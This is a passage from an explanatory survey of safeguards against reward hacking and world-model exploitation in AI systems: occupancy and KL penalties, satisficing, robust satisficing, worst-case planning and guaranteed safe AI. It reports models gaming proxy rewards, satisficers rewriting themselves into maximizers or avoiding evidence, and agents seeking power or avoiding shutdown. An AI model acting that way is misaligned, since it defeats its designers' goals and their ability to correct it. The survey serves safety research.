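For the chatbot, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent. The difference between KL and χ² was small, but χ² was more consistent. When another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the base policy's, the χ² versions won between 52% and 54% of the time in each of the five runs. The KL versions had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one of their runs won only 12% of the time.

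These figures are optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the penalty strength. In the glucose task, only three of the seven strengths they tried for occupancy χ² beat the base policy. Simply setting the strength to 0.2 × σ_proxy might have worked, though. That was the best strength in the traffic, glucose and tomato tasks, and in the pandemic task it scored −12.18, about the same as the base policy. This rule comes from hindsight and would need testing on new tasks.

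Occupancy is also hard to measure in practice. The method trains a neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the system's visits from the base policy's, and uses its output to estimate the occupancy ratio. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original implementation was undertrained, so the system still visited state-action pairs that the base policy never reached. More training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks the discriminator flagged no such pairs, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones. Their own method optimizes the stronger bound, and it achieved better worst-case rewards than the original and a competitive true reward. They also chose r by worst-case reward, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

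### When the world model is wrong

In all five tasks, the system was trained and evaluated in the same environment, so the experiments did not test prediction errors. The theorem does cover such errors when the world model is used only to compute the proxy reward and the occupancy measures come from real visits, because the bound holds regardless of why the proxy differs from the true reward. But if the system trains inside a world model, the penalty, like Kosoy's limit on state visits, applies only to predicted visits.

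The following two-state example is a new argument, not a result from the literature. A robot works in a room and can take a shortcut that really drops it into a pit for good. The world model predicts that the robot will stay in the room. The base policy takes the shortcut in 0.01% of steps and the system takes it in 1%. With γ = 0.99:

| Quantity | In the world model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's time in the pit | 0% | 1% |
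| System's time in the pit | 0% | 50% |
| χ² between states visited | 0 | 24.5 |
| χ² between state-action pairs | 0.98 | 24.8 |
| KL between actions in the room | 0.036 nats | 0.036 nats |

A penalty on predicted states would be zero, although the robot spends half its time in the pit. Including actions in the penalty helps somewhat, because the system takes the shortcut more often than the base policy does. But the penalty depends on √χ², so it is still only a fifth of what it would be with accurate predictions.

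The action-level KL divergence is the same in both columns because it depends only on what each policy does in the room. Bounding it also limits drift in the states reached, but only loosely. If the divergence is at most 0.036 nats in every state, the KL divergence between occupancy measures is at most 0.036 × 100 = 3.6 nats, whatever the shortcut does. That limit would still allow the robot to spend about 87% of its time in the pit.

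Lowering the limit to 0.001 nats per step would keep the time in the pit to about 8%, but the frequency of an action that the base policy takes 10% of the time could then rise only to about 11.4%. An action-level limit strict enough to control the states over a long task therefore leaves little room for improvement. An occupancy limit allows more improvement but depends on accurate predictions.

A designer could instead measure occupancy by running the system in the real world, but here that means letting the robot fall into the pit. As with Kosoy's method, the designer could also add a limit on actions, which still applies when the model is wrong.

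### Language-model agents on long tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues expected action and occupancy penalties to diverge once language models were trained to use tools or hold long conversations. Their proof that the two penalties are equivalent for text no longer applies there, because tools can return unpredictable results and different sequences of actions can leave a computer in the same state. Reward hacking also occurs in these settings. On the multi-step tool tasks of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked rewards much more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same reinforcement learning.

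*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in language models learning to solve mathematics and programming problems. It compared the model being updated with the slightly older version that had generated its training responses. The probability ratio between the two stayed fairly steady for individual tokens along a response, but the ratio for all the text so far moved further from 1. The text so far is the state, so token-level limits miss this drift. The paper's method takes the preceding text into account and tightens the limit at later positions. It raised average scores by up to 48% in mathematics and 12% in programming over GRPO, a widely used training method, and kept training from collapsing.

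This is a weaker safeguard than an occupancy penalty toward a trusted base policy. It compares the model with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still add up. It also limits the geometric mean of the token ratios, not their product. Over 10,000 tokens, a mean of 1.001 makes a text about 22,000 times as likely.

*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar contrast. With a fixed action-level KL budget, the divergence between the model's responses and the starting model's stayed nearly flat, while the probabilities the model assigned to possible prompts kept drifting. But the training prompts came from a fixed source, so the drift was in the model and not in the situations it encountered.

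*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) studies interactive agents, a setting closer to the one Laidlaw and colleagues had in mind. It attributes drift to repeated training on a small pool of tasks, and notes that some recent training methods benefit from dropping the KL penalty when they have plenty of fresh data. Rewards for partial progress are another source of drift, because they are imperfect proxies for success.

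None of these studies tests an occupancy penalty toward a trusted base policy on agents that use tools. Drift in the states reached would be harder to measure for such agents than in the glucose task, where the state is mostly a patient's recent glucose and insulin history. An agent working on a computer rarely encounters exactly the same files and messages twice, so the discriminator would have to identify which new states resemble ones that the base policy reaches.

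## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

*Satisficing* limits how high a score a system tries to reach, whereas occupancy penalties, KL regularization and quantilization keep the system near a base policy. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s to describe how people who can't compare every option look until they find one that is good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a standard version for learning systems, in which the system explores until it finds an action worth more than its aspiration level, and then keeps choosing that action.

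The usual argument for satisficing is that it shortens the search. In AI safety, the hope is instead that a system that needs only a moderate score has no reason to look for extreme plans, where errors in the score are likely to be largest.

### Three rules with one name

At least three rules are called satisficing. In the running example, the good plans and both kinds of exploiting plan meet a threshold of 3.

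| Rule | Average true value at threshold 3 |
|---|---|
| Take any plan that scores at least 3 | Anything from −100 to 3 |
| Sample from the base policy among plans that score at least 3 | 1.97 |
| Maximize the score, counting anything above 3 as 3 | Anything from −100 to 3 |

Taking any acceptable plan guarantees nothing, because a maximizer's favorite plan is acceptable too. The result depends on how the system searches. If it considers plans in the order people would think of them, it will probably stop at a good one, but a planner that climbs quickly toward high scores may reach an exploiting plan first. Setting the threshold relative to the best available score makes this worse. Only exploiting plans come within 10% of the top score of 10. (As an earlier section showed, reversed rankings also remain among near-optimal policies.)

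Sampling from the base policy above a threshold is quantilization in which the designer sets the minimum score instead of q. The share of the base policy that reaches that score, here 10%, becomes q. Simon's stopping rule does exactly this if the system draws plans from the base policy one at a time and takes the first that scores at least 3, which takes ten draws on average. If the threshold is too high for ordinary good work to reach, the system keeps drawing until it finds an exploiting plan. At a threshold of 5, q falls to 0.1% and the search takes about a thousand draws on average.

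Limiting the number of draws prevents this. Suppose the system stops after ten draws and uses the last plan if none was acceptable. No plan can then be more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. With a threshold of 3, the average true value is 1.63, compared with 1.28 for best-of-10, because the system stops at the first acceptable plan instead of searching for a higher score. With the threshold mistakenly set at 5, the average is 0.19, which is worse than the base policy's 1.097 but far better than −100.

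When a system maximizes a capped score, all acceptable plans tie only if their outcomes are certain. Suppose the cap is 3, and the world model predicts that a good plan has a 99% chance of scoring 3 and otherwise scores 0, while an exploiting plan is certain to score at least 3. Their expected capped scores are 2.97 and 3. Maximizing the capped score here means maximizing the probability of reaching the cap, so the system always takes the exploiting plan.

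### Building or becoming a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) uses "satisficer" to mean an agent that requires only a high enough *expected* score. If its target is nine paperclips, it is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer with a capped score would keep counting them to make sure.

Armstrong objects to satisficers because turning into a maximizer is an easy way for them to meet almost any target. A maximizer with the same goal would achieve at least as much in expectation as the satisficer could. If meeting the target directly is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, the satisficer may well choose to rewrite itself as a maximizer.

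Several readers correctly replied that a satisficer already on course to meet its target has no reason to become a maximizer. But it has no reason not to either, and one reader gave an example in which a satisficer must become a maximizer to meet its target. A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a final round, where the host offers her 9 and then, if she declines, 10. If she stays a satisficer, she will accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she becomes a maximizer, she will wait for the 10, which raises her expected prize to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

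An agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, because it could plan to decline the 9. In this example it would behave just like a maximizer. But when several strategies meet the target, it could use some other rule to choose among them, so it may not always act like a maximizer.

Another reply was to cap the number of paperclips instead of the expected number. Under Armstrong's definition, a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets the target, because the expected number is ten. If the number itself is capped, that gamble is worth almost nothing. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, just with a bounded utility function.

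Some readers worried less that a satisficer would become a maximizer than that it would build one. Building an assistant that maximizes resources could be a simple way to meet a modest target, and the assistant might keep going after the satisficer had finished. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes two separate weaknesses of satisficers. They can design successors that aren't satisficers, and they sometimes prefer to become maximizers themselves.

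This objection is strongest against a system that is free to choose any acceptable plan. A system that samples plans from a trusted base policy has the same protection as a quantilizer, provided people rarely build maximizers.

Alexander Turner's work on *retargetable* decision rules raises a related concern. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* illustrates this with three cards, two grouped together and one alone. An agent values the cards at 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks at random among those worth at least 3. It always picks from the pair in two of the six possible orders and does so half the time in the other four, so it never favors the single card. The paper proves that satisficers, maximizers, minimizers and agents that choose randomly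 but favor higher values all share this kind of tendency. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also compares four decision rules.

The concern is that a satisficer would lean toward gaining resources or avoiding shutdown under most goals, because these actions keep more outcomes available. But this result assumes that the satisficer is equally likely to choose each acceptable outcome. A base policy in which people rarely seize resources would give little weight to outcomes that involve seizing them, however many there are.

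### Aiming for a range

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong traced the problem with satisficing to the lack of an upper limit. If one policy meets a minimum expected score, every policy with a higher expected score meets it too, so maximizing is always allowed. An agent that must keep its expected score between, say, 4 and 6 is not allowed to maximize it if the maximum is above 6.

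Such agents can behave strangely. In Armstrong's example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. A maximizer would average 8.3. If the agent has to fix a choice for each pair in advance, without randomizing, it can average between 4 and 6 only by having circular preferences, such as 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. Those choices average exactly 5, but no utility function could produce them.

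Armstrong also identified a more serious flaw. The agent can follow an extreme policy some of the time and offset it with a useless one. In the running example, a system that must average a score of 3 could always choose good plans. It could also choose exploiting plans two times in nine and ordinary plans the rest of the time:

average proxy score = (2/9) × 10 + (7/9) × 1 = 3

average true value = (2/9) × (−100) + (7/9) × 1 ≈ −21.4

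A commenter pointed out that the agent could also meet its target by managing its own beliefs. Armstrong agreed that it might avoid evidence that could move its expectation outside the target range, such as a video that would settle the question.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) developed this approach into a planning algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user describes the task with several measurements and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. This *aspiration set* must be convex, so any weighted average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. In one example, the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

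With a single measurement, the aspiration is an interval, and the algorithm works like this:

1. For every state and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still achieve.
2. Pick any action, perhaps at random or by a safety criterion.
3. Move the interval just far enough to fit within what that action can achieve, and shrink it if necessary.
4. If the interval had to move, pick a second action that moves it the other way. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that keep the average within the original interval and make the freely picked action as likely as possible.
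5. Take the action, see what state results, and calculate a new interval for that state.

Dima and colleagues proved that the expected total always ends up in the original interval if that interval is achievable. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions. An agent that, like a satisficer, starts with only a minimum target may later acquire upper limits as its intervals shrink, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

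The proof requires a world model with the correct transition probabilities and a task with finitely many states, none of which is visited twice. The proof also allows the mixture that averages −21.4 in the running example. If the agent picks an ordinary plan in step 2, it needs a second plan with a score above 3, which can be an exploiting plan.

More measurements can help with specification errors. The user could require, for instance, that the probability of a market crash stay below some limit. But this works only if the user thinks of the crash and the world model predicts it.

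To guard against other dangers, the design uses the agent's freedom to choose among actions. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that differ little from a default policy, such as one learned from people, and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria and argue, by analogy with quantilizers, that a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This seems right if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, again an assumption about the distribution the agent samples from. Their numerical experiments measured how many steps part of the calculation takes, not whether the resulting agents are safer.

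### Raising the threshold

How much a satisficer gains from a higher threshold depends on the tails of the error distribution, as with KL regularization. Kwa and colleagues suggest modeling a satisficer as a system that samples from the base policy among plans that score at least t. A plan's score is its true value plus an independent error. They proved one result for each kind of tail.

- Under heavy-tailed error, average true value returns to the base policy's average as t rises. The proof assumes that when two independent errors add up to something huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. It also assumes that extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.
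- Under light-tailed error, average true value grows without limit as t rises. Here each additional unit of error must eventually become rarer by an ever larger factor, which holds for the normal distribution but not for an exponential one. True value must have a finite average and no upper limit.

Both results follow from how much error a plan needs to pass the threshold t. A plan with true value v passes only if its error is at least t − v. When errors have heavy tails and t is high, an error of at least t − v is hardly more common than one of at least t, so better plans are almost no more likely to pass than worse ones. When errors have light tails, a plan that needs one unit less error is many times as likely to pass, and this advantage grows with t.

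The next table assumes that true value has a standard normal distribution, which gives the base policy an average of zero.

| Threshold t | True value, standard normal error | True value, error above x with probability 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N with N up to 65,536. When the error was normally distributed, true value kept rising with N. In five of the six combinations they tried with moderately heavy-tailed error, true value rose at first, then began to decline at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. With an extremely heavy-tailed error (the Lévy distribution), true value never rose significantly above zero.

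A high threshold is therefore safe only under conditions that are hard to verify. One of these is the independence discussed earlier, which probably fails in practice.

### Capping rewards during training

Capping every reward removes the heavy upper tail, which limits how much a single response can add to the average. Researchers have long used this technique to train agents on Atari games, commonly clipping each change in score to between −1 and 1.

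Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a proxy reward with no cap. The proxy was the score from a reward model, which they treated as the true value, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many uses of "the". Later, its responses contained a very high number of them, and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this result, and that they built the error to be heavy-tailed.

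The cap has to apply to each reward, not to the average. Suppose training maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, minus the KL divergence from the base policy. If rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can use rare, extreme exploits to bring the bounded function near its maximum with almost no divergence. Every near-optimal policy therefore stays so close to the base policy that its true value is about the same.

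At best, a cap gives an exploit the same score as good work. If excellent normal responses reach the cap, a page of "the" may reach it too. A KL penalty then favors whichever response is more likely under the base policy, as in the earlier example with scores capped at 3, but a system without the penalty could pick either. The level of the cap also matters. In that example, a cap of 1 would give every plan the same score, so the system would imitate the base policy, while a cap of 10 would change nothing.

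### Meeting a target despite model error

*Robust satisficing* uses a threshold differently, to choose the plan that can tolerate the most error in the world model and still reach the threshold. In info-gap theory, which Ben-Haim developed, a plan's robustness is the largest model error at which its score is still sure to reach the threshold. A lower threshold leaves more room for error, and the designer doesn't have to estimate how large the error is likely to be.

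*Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023) uses a related method that allows some shortfall but makes it grow as slowly as possible with the size of the error. The method performed better on new data by several measures in a portfolio problem and a network lot-sizing problem, and they describe this improvement as easing the optimizer's curse. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) develops statistical theory for the method, including confidence intervals.

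Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, extended it to sequences of decisions. Like Kosoy's program, theirs plans how much discounted time the system spends on each action in each state. The planned reward must reach a target τ. Under the estimated transition probabilities, the time planned for each state must also match the time the system would really spend there. Under any other transition probabilities the plan may assign too much time to some states, by at most

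rate for that state × distance from the estimated transition probabilities

and the program minimizes the sum of these rates, K. A short calculation turns this into a guarantee about reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max,

true return ≥ τ − R_max × K × distance / (1 − γ)

The bound holds for every set of transition probabilities, but it is loose when the distance is large. If τ equals the best return possible under the estimated model, the program gives the same policy as ordinary planning, and lower values of τ give more robust policies.

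Ruan and colleagues tested this on River Swim, a small standard task in which an agent swims against a current. They planned with the true transition probabilities and then ran the policies under 1,000 altered versions of those probabilities. The last column below is the predicted return plus their median difference.

| Method | Predicted return | Median difference | Approximate median return |
|---|---|---|---|
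| Ordinary planning | 58.6 | −4.4 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing, target 90% of the best | 52.7 | +0.9 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing, target 80% | 46.9 | +6.1 | 53.0 |
| Planning for the worst case, smallest set of models | 38.6 | +15.6 | 54.2 |
| Planning for the worst case, largest set of models | 11.3 | +43.0 | 54.3 |

Robust satisficing gave a much more realistic prediction than planning for the worst case, though every method had about the same typical return. But in a separate test, the researchers estimated the transition probabilities from small samples and tuned each method by cross-validation. In most cases, robust satisficing had both the best average and the best results among the poorer runs.

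All of this concerns prediction errors, since Ruan and colleagues treat the rewards and the target as given. That assumption matters in the running example. Suppose the target is 2 and a model error of size h can lower the score of a good plan by h, the score of a plan that exploits a specification gap also by h, and the score of a plan that exploits a prediction error by 110h.

| Kind of plan | Score | Largest error at which it still reaches 2 |
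|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | Never reaches 2 |
| Good | 3 | 1 |
| Exploits a prediction error | 10 | 0.07 |
| Exploits a specification gap | 10 | 8 |

The system rejects the plan that exploits a prediction error because that plan scores high only if the world model is almost exactly right. It chooses the plan that exploits the specification gap, which has a true value of −100, because a score so far above the target leaves the most room for error. If the designer fixes the specification, the system, unlike a maximizer, picks a good plan and earns 3, even though the world model is still wrong.

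The protection against prediction errors depends on knowing how sensitive each plan is to them. If the designer considers only errors in a robot's estimated speed, a route through a wall that the model mistakes for open space will look as robust as any other short route.

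## Planning for the worst case over many world models

Robust satisficing fixes a target and looks for the plan that tolerates the most model error. In worst-case planning, the designer instead chooses a set of plausible world models, and the system picks the plan whose lowest score across those models is highest. The system can still search as hard as before, but the scoring protects against model error because a plan that does well only if one particular model is right scores poorly under the others.

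### Robust Markov decision processes

A *robust Markov decision process* has a set of candidate transition probabilities instead of a single version, and sometimes a set of candidate reward functions too. A policy's *robust value* is its lowest value under any candidate. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) describes planning in a robust Markov decision process as a game in which the system picks a policy and an imagined adversary then picks the worst model for that policy.

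If the adversary may pick a different model for every state and action, the system can find the best policy as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess at the value of every state.
2. For each action in a state, calculate the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, once for each model.
3. Keep the lowest result as that action's score.
4. Set the state's value to its highest action score.
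5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values settle, then take the highest-scoring action in each state.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction, the goal is worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The corridor reaches the goal in three steps, so it is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. In one world model, the robot can walk through a wall and reach the goal in one step, which is worth 9. In the other, it bumps into the wall and stays at the junction, so the move is worth 0.9 × 7.29 ≈ 6.56. An ordinary planner that uses only the first model sends the robot into the wall. The robust planner scores that move at its worst-case value of 6.56, so it chooses the corridor.

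If the true model is in the set, the policy's real value is at least its robust value, however hard the system searched. This lower bound can be very low, though. In the River Swim experiment described earlier, planning over the largest set of models predicted a return of 11.3 when the typical return was about 54.

The set's structure also matters because it determines whether the adversary can combine parts of different models. Suppose there are two doors and two models, and a different door is locked in each model. If both doors are in one room and the adversary must use the same model for the whole room, a robot that flips a coin gets through at least half the time, while one that always picks the same door may never get through. If the adversary can choose a model for each action separately, it can lock both doors, and flipping a coin doesn't help. The same happens when the doors are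 in different rooms and the adversary chooses separately for each room. In both cases, the robot plans as if both doors were locked, even though neither model has both locked.

Designers accept this extra pessimism because it makes the calculation feasible. Derman and colleagues explain that robust planning takes polynomial time if the adversary chooses separately for each state, an assumption called *rectangularity*, but can be NP-hard otherwise. Even with this assumption, robust planning can be slow. On a grid of 25 squares, their ordinary planner took 0.01 seconds and their robust planner took about 100 to 120 seconds.

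### A second model in the running example

We can add a second world model to the running example. It makes the same predictions as the first for every plan except the one that exploits the first model's error, and it predicts that plan's outcome correctly.

| Kind of plan | Score, first model | Score, second model | Worst-case score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
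| Good | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploits a prediction error | 10 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Exploits a specification gap | 10 | 10 | 10 | −100 |

Worst-case planning rejects the mispredicted plan but then picks the plan that exploits the gap in the goal specification, which has a true value of −100. Both models correctly predict the outcome of that plan, so they make the same prediction, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help.

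A quantilizer can use the worst-case scores as its ranking. With q = 0.1, the top tenth of the base distribution then consists of the specification-gap plans (0.05%), the good plans (9.9%) and a sliver of ordinary ones (0.05%):

average true value = 0.005 × (−100) + 0.99 × 3 + 0.005 × 1 = 2.475

Without the second model, the quantilizer averaged 1.97. The next table compares the methods when the designer has also repaired one of the two sources of error. Repairing the world model means the first model predicts correctly too.

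| Method | Both errors present | Specification repaired | World model repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing, first model only | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Worst-case planning, both models | −100 | 3 | −100 |
| Quantilizing, first model only | 1.97 | 2.475 | 2.475 |
| Quantilizing on worst-case scores | 2.475 | 2.98 | 2.475 |

Worst-case planning does best when the specification is right, since it gets the full 3, but its caution doesn't help when the specification is wrong.

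All this depends on the second model being right about the mispredicted plan, or at least pessimistic enough about it. Different models can do this for different plans, but every mispredicted plan needs at least one. Suppose the second model catches 99% of the mispredicted plans and shares the first model's error about the rest. Even with a perfect specification, a worst-case planner would find one of the remaining 1% and score −100. The quantilizer on worst-case scores would barely be affected, averaging 2.47 with both errors present.

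Every model in a set can easily miss the same possibility. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that did not model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person. Even with a hundred models, worst-case planning would have treated driving on as safe if none of them included trapped pedestrians.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to prove that an AI system is safe before using it, much as engineers certify aircraft. Their proposal has three parts: a world model or a set of them, a safety specification, and a *verifier*. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

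"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator, through causal models audited by human experts, to abstractions proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest-ranked option uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to proofs short enough for people to check.

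Worst-case planning is used where probabilities are hard to justify. Human behavior is the main example. Nobody can write a readable model that accurately predicts what a person will do, but a designer can describe a set of things the person might do and require the verifier to check every one. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitors that check the model's assumptions on the road and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. The monitors help protect against a set of models that is too small, provided they detect the failure in time.

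A guarantee of this kind can only be as reliable as its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real environment with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 37% over a thousand steps. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

Selection makes ε harder to estimate, because ε must hold for the policy the system actually chose. A search for high scores favors policies that the model mispredicts, so an error rate measured on ordinary behavior may be far too low. Quantilizing over whole plans limits this effect, because mispredicted plans can be at most 1/q times as common as they are in ordinary behavior.

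An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, since such plans require good prediction. This inference seems hasty, because a system may predict well whether its plan will achieve the goal while predicting the side effects badly, and verification depends on predicting the side effects. People should also be able to read the verifier's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that readability and accuracy may conflict.

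They also acknowledge that specifications are hard to write. They cite Goodhart's law and say that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. One of their requirements is that the specification can be satisfied completely, so that optimization pressure can stop at that point.

In the running example, the value of the accepted plans then depends heavily on what proposes them. Suppose the verifier accepts any plan that scores at least 3 under both models. Good plans pass, and so do plans that exploit the specification gap. If a maximizer proposes the plans, every accepted plan may be worth −100, whereas accepted plans from the base policy average 2.48. The guaranteed safe AI framework doesn't restrict how the underlying system works, so it permits either proposer.

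The framework also allows a designer to plan for the worst case over several specifications. If a second specification counted the missing harm, the specification-gap plan would score −100 under it, and worst-case planning would pick a good plan. But somebody has to think of the harm first. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by producing cases where two candidate specifications differ. That would expose many mistakes, but not an omission that both specifications share.

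The proposal looks strongest for narrow tasks, where the specification can cover most of what matters and the world model needs to include little of the outside world. Its examples include building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and translating a program into another programming language with a proof that both versions do the same thing.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

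For most learned world models, nobody can list all the plausible alternatives. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same task, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The system then maximizes

predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm done by the prediction error, the penalized score is a floor on what the specification would really award, as in worst-case planning.

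In the running example, the two models' scores for the mispredicted plan differ by 110, so any λ above about 0.064 lowers its score from 10 to below the good plan's 3. The specification-gap plan receives no penalty at any λ.

Researchers developed these methods mainly for learning from a fixed dataset, where the system cannot try out actions in the real world. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, as above. MOReL discourages the policy from entering uncertain regions by ending the imagined episode with a low reward when it does. COMBO doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, because it lowers the value it assigns to actions that appear in imagined episodes but not in the data. Adversarial methods go further and train the world model to predict low rewards for the policy while still fitting the data.

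The main alternative is a *behavior constraint*, which keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data. It works for the same reason as quantilization or KL regularization, and like them, it doesn't require knowing which predictions are wrong. In the running example with a perfect specification, a maximizer with an uncertainty penalty scores 3 if the ensemble disagrees about the mispredicted plan, but −100 if the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer. The quantilizer scores 2.475 in both cases.

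Ensembles sometimes agree on wrong answers. In the DINO-WM experiment described at the beginning, the recorded positions in the training data moved only half as far as the images showed. Any number of models trained on that data would probably have learned the same mistake, so comparing their predictions would not have revealed it.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) directly compares regularization with worst-case training. The regularized method, *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*, gives a bonus for varied actions, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniformly random policy. It was compared with two methods designed for robustness, which trained against an opponent that disturbed the system. The test changed the masses of simulated robots after training. With a large bonus, maximum entropy learning did at least as well as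 the other two methods, although it is much simpler. The comparison covers only one kind of disturbance and five training runs per method, and a uniformly random policy is a very different reference point from trusted human behavior.

Chen and colleagues' own concern is about where the next data come from. A policy that avoids uncertain regions collects no data there, so the world model never improves in them. This is harmless until a disturbance pushes the system into one. They prove that a policy's real and predicted values differ by at most

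2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × average model error

where the average runs over the states and actions that the policy really visits, and R_max is the largest size of a reward. At γ = 0.9 with rewards between −1 and 1, an average error of 1% allows a difference of 1.8, while values can range from −10 to 10. After a disturbance, the policy visits different states. If it visits none of them more than κ times as often as usual, the average model error is at most κ times the usual one. If there is no such limit, neither is there any guarantee. This is the density ratio again, with normal operation as the base policy.

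Chen and colleagues' method, RECON, uses two policies that share a world model. The main policy imitates an expert and is penalized for uncertainty. The other policy, the explorer, is rewarded for uncertainty, but only in states from which the main policy seems able to return to expert-like behavior. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in short bursts, and the main policy acts for the rest. Only the main policy is used after training. Across eight simulated tasks, with the same amount of real interaction for each method, they report consistent gains in performance, robustness and sample efficiency.

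For a system that could do serious damage, the explorer is the weak point. It deliberately takes actions with uncertain outcomes in the real world, and it relies on the world model to judge whether the main policy could recover, even though its purpose is to find that model's errors. If the model is confidently wrong, the explorer could enter a state from which the main policy can't recover.

### Repairing the world model

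Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that uncertainty penalties and behavior constraints both gain robustness by giving up exploration and generalization. Their method, RENEW, corrects the world model instead. It uses judgments about which of two imagined episodes is more realistic, as in the maze example at the beginning, and makes the more realistic one more probable under the model. The comparisons concentrate on states where predictions differ across an ensemble.

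Experiments on mazes tested this, starting from models trained on 500 real transitions and using 1,600 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of transitions predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Directing the questions can also keep training from making the model worse. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 evenly spread comparisons made the pretrained model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that evenly spread questions risk overwriting predictions that were already correct.

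Comparisons carry little information. Learning a model from scratch took about a million of them to match a thousand ordinary transitions, even though a program that knew the true answers supplied the labels. The maze results measure prediction accuracy, not whether a planner stops exploiting the model. At 97.2% accuracy, the model still gets almost 3% of transitions wrong, and a planner can exploit a single wall missing from the model. The method looks for errors where the ensemble disagrees, so it is also likely to miss errors on which the ensemble agrees.

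Even a perfect repair would do nothing about a specification gap, since people judge only whether the predicted events are realistic.

### Policy penalties as imagined adversaries

Worst-case planning and penalties on the policy are often the same defense against errors in the score. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing it against an adversary who may alter the rewards within a certain set.

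For a single choice of plan, the result is easy to check. Let the adversary subtract c(a) from the score of each plan a, where c(a) may be negative, and allow only changes for which

Σ D(a) × exp(c(a)/β) ≤ 1

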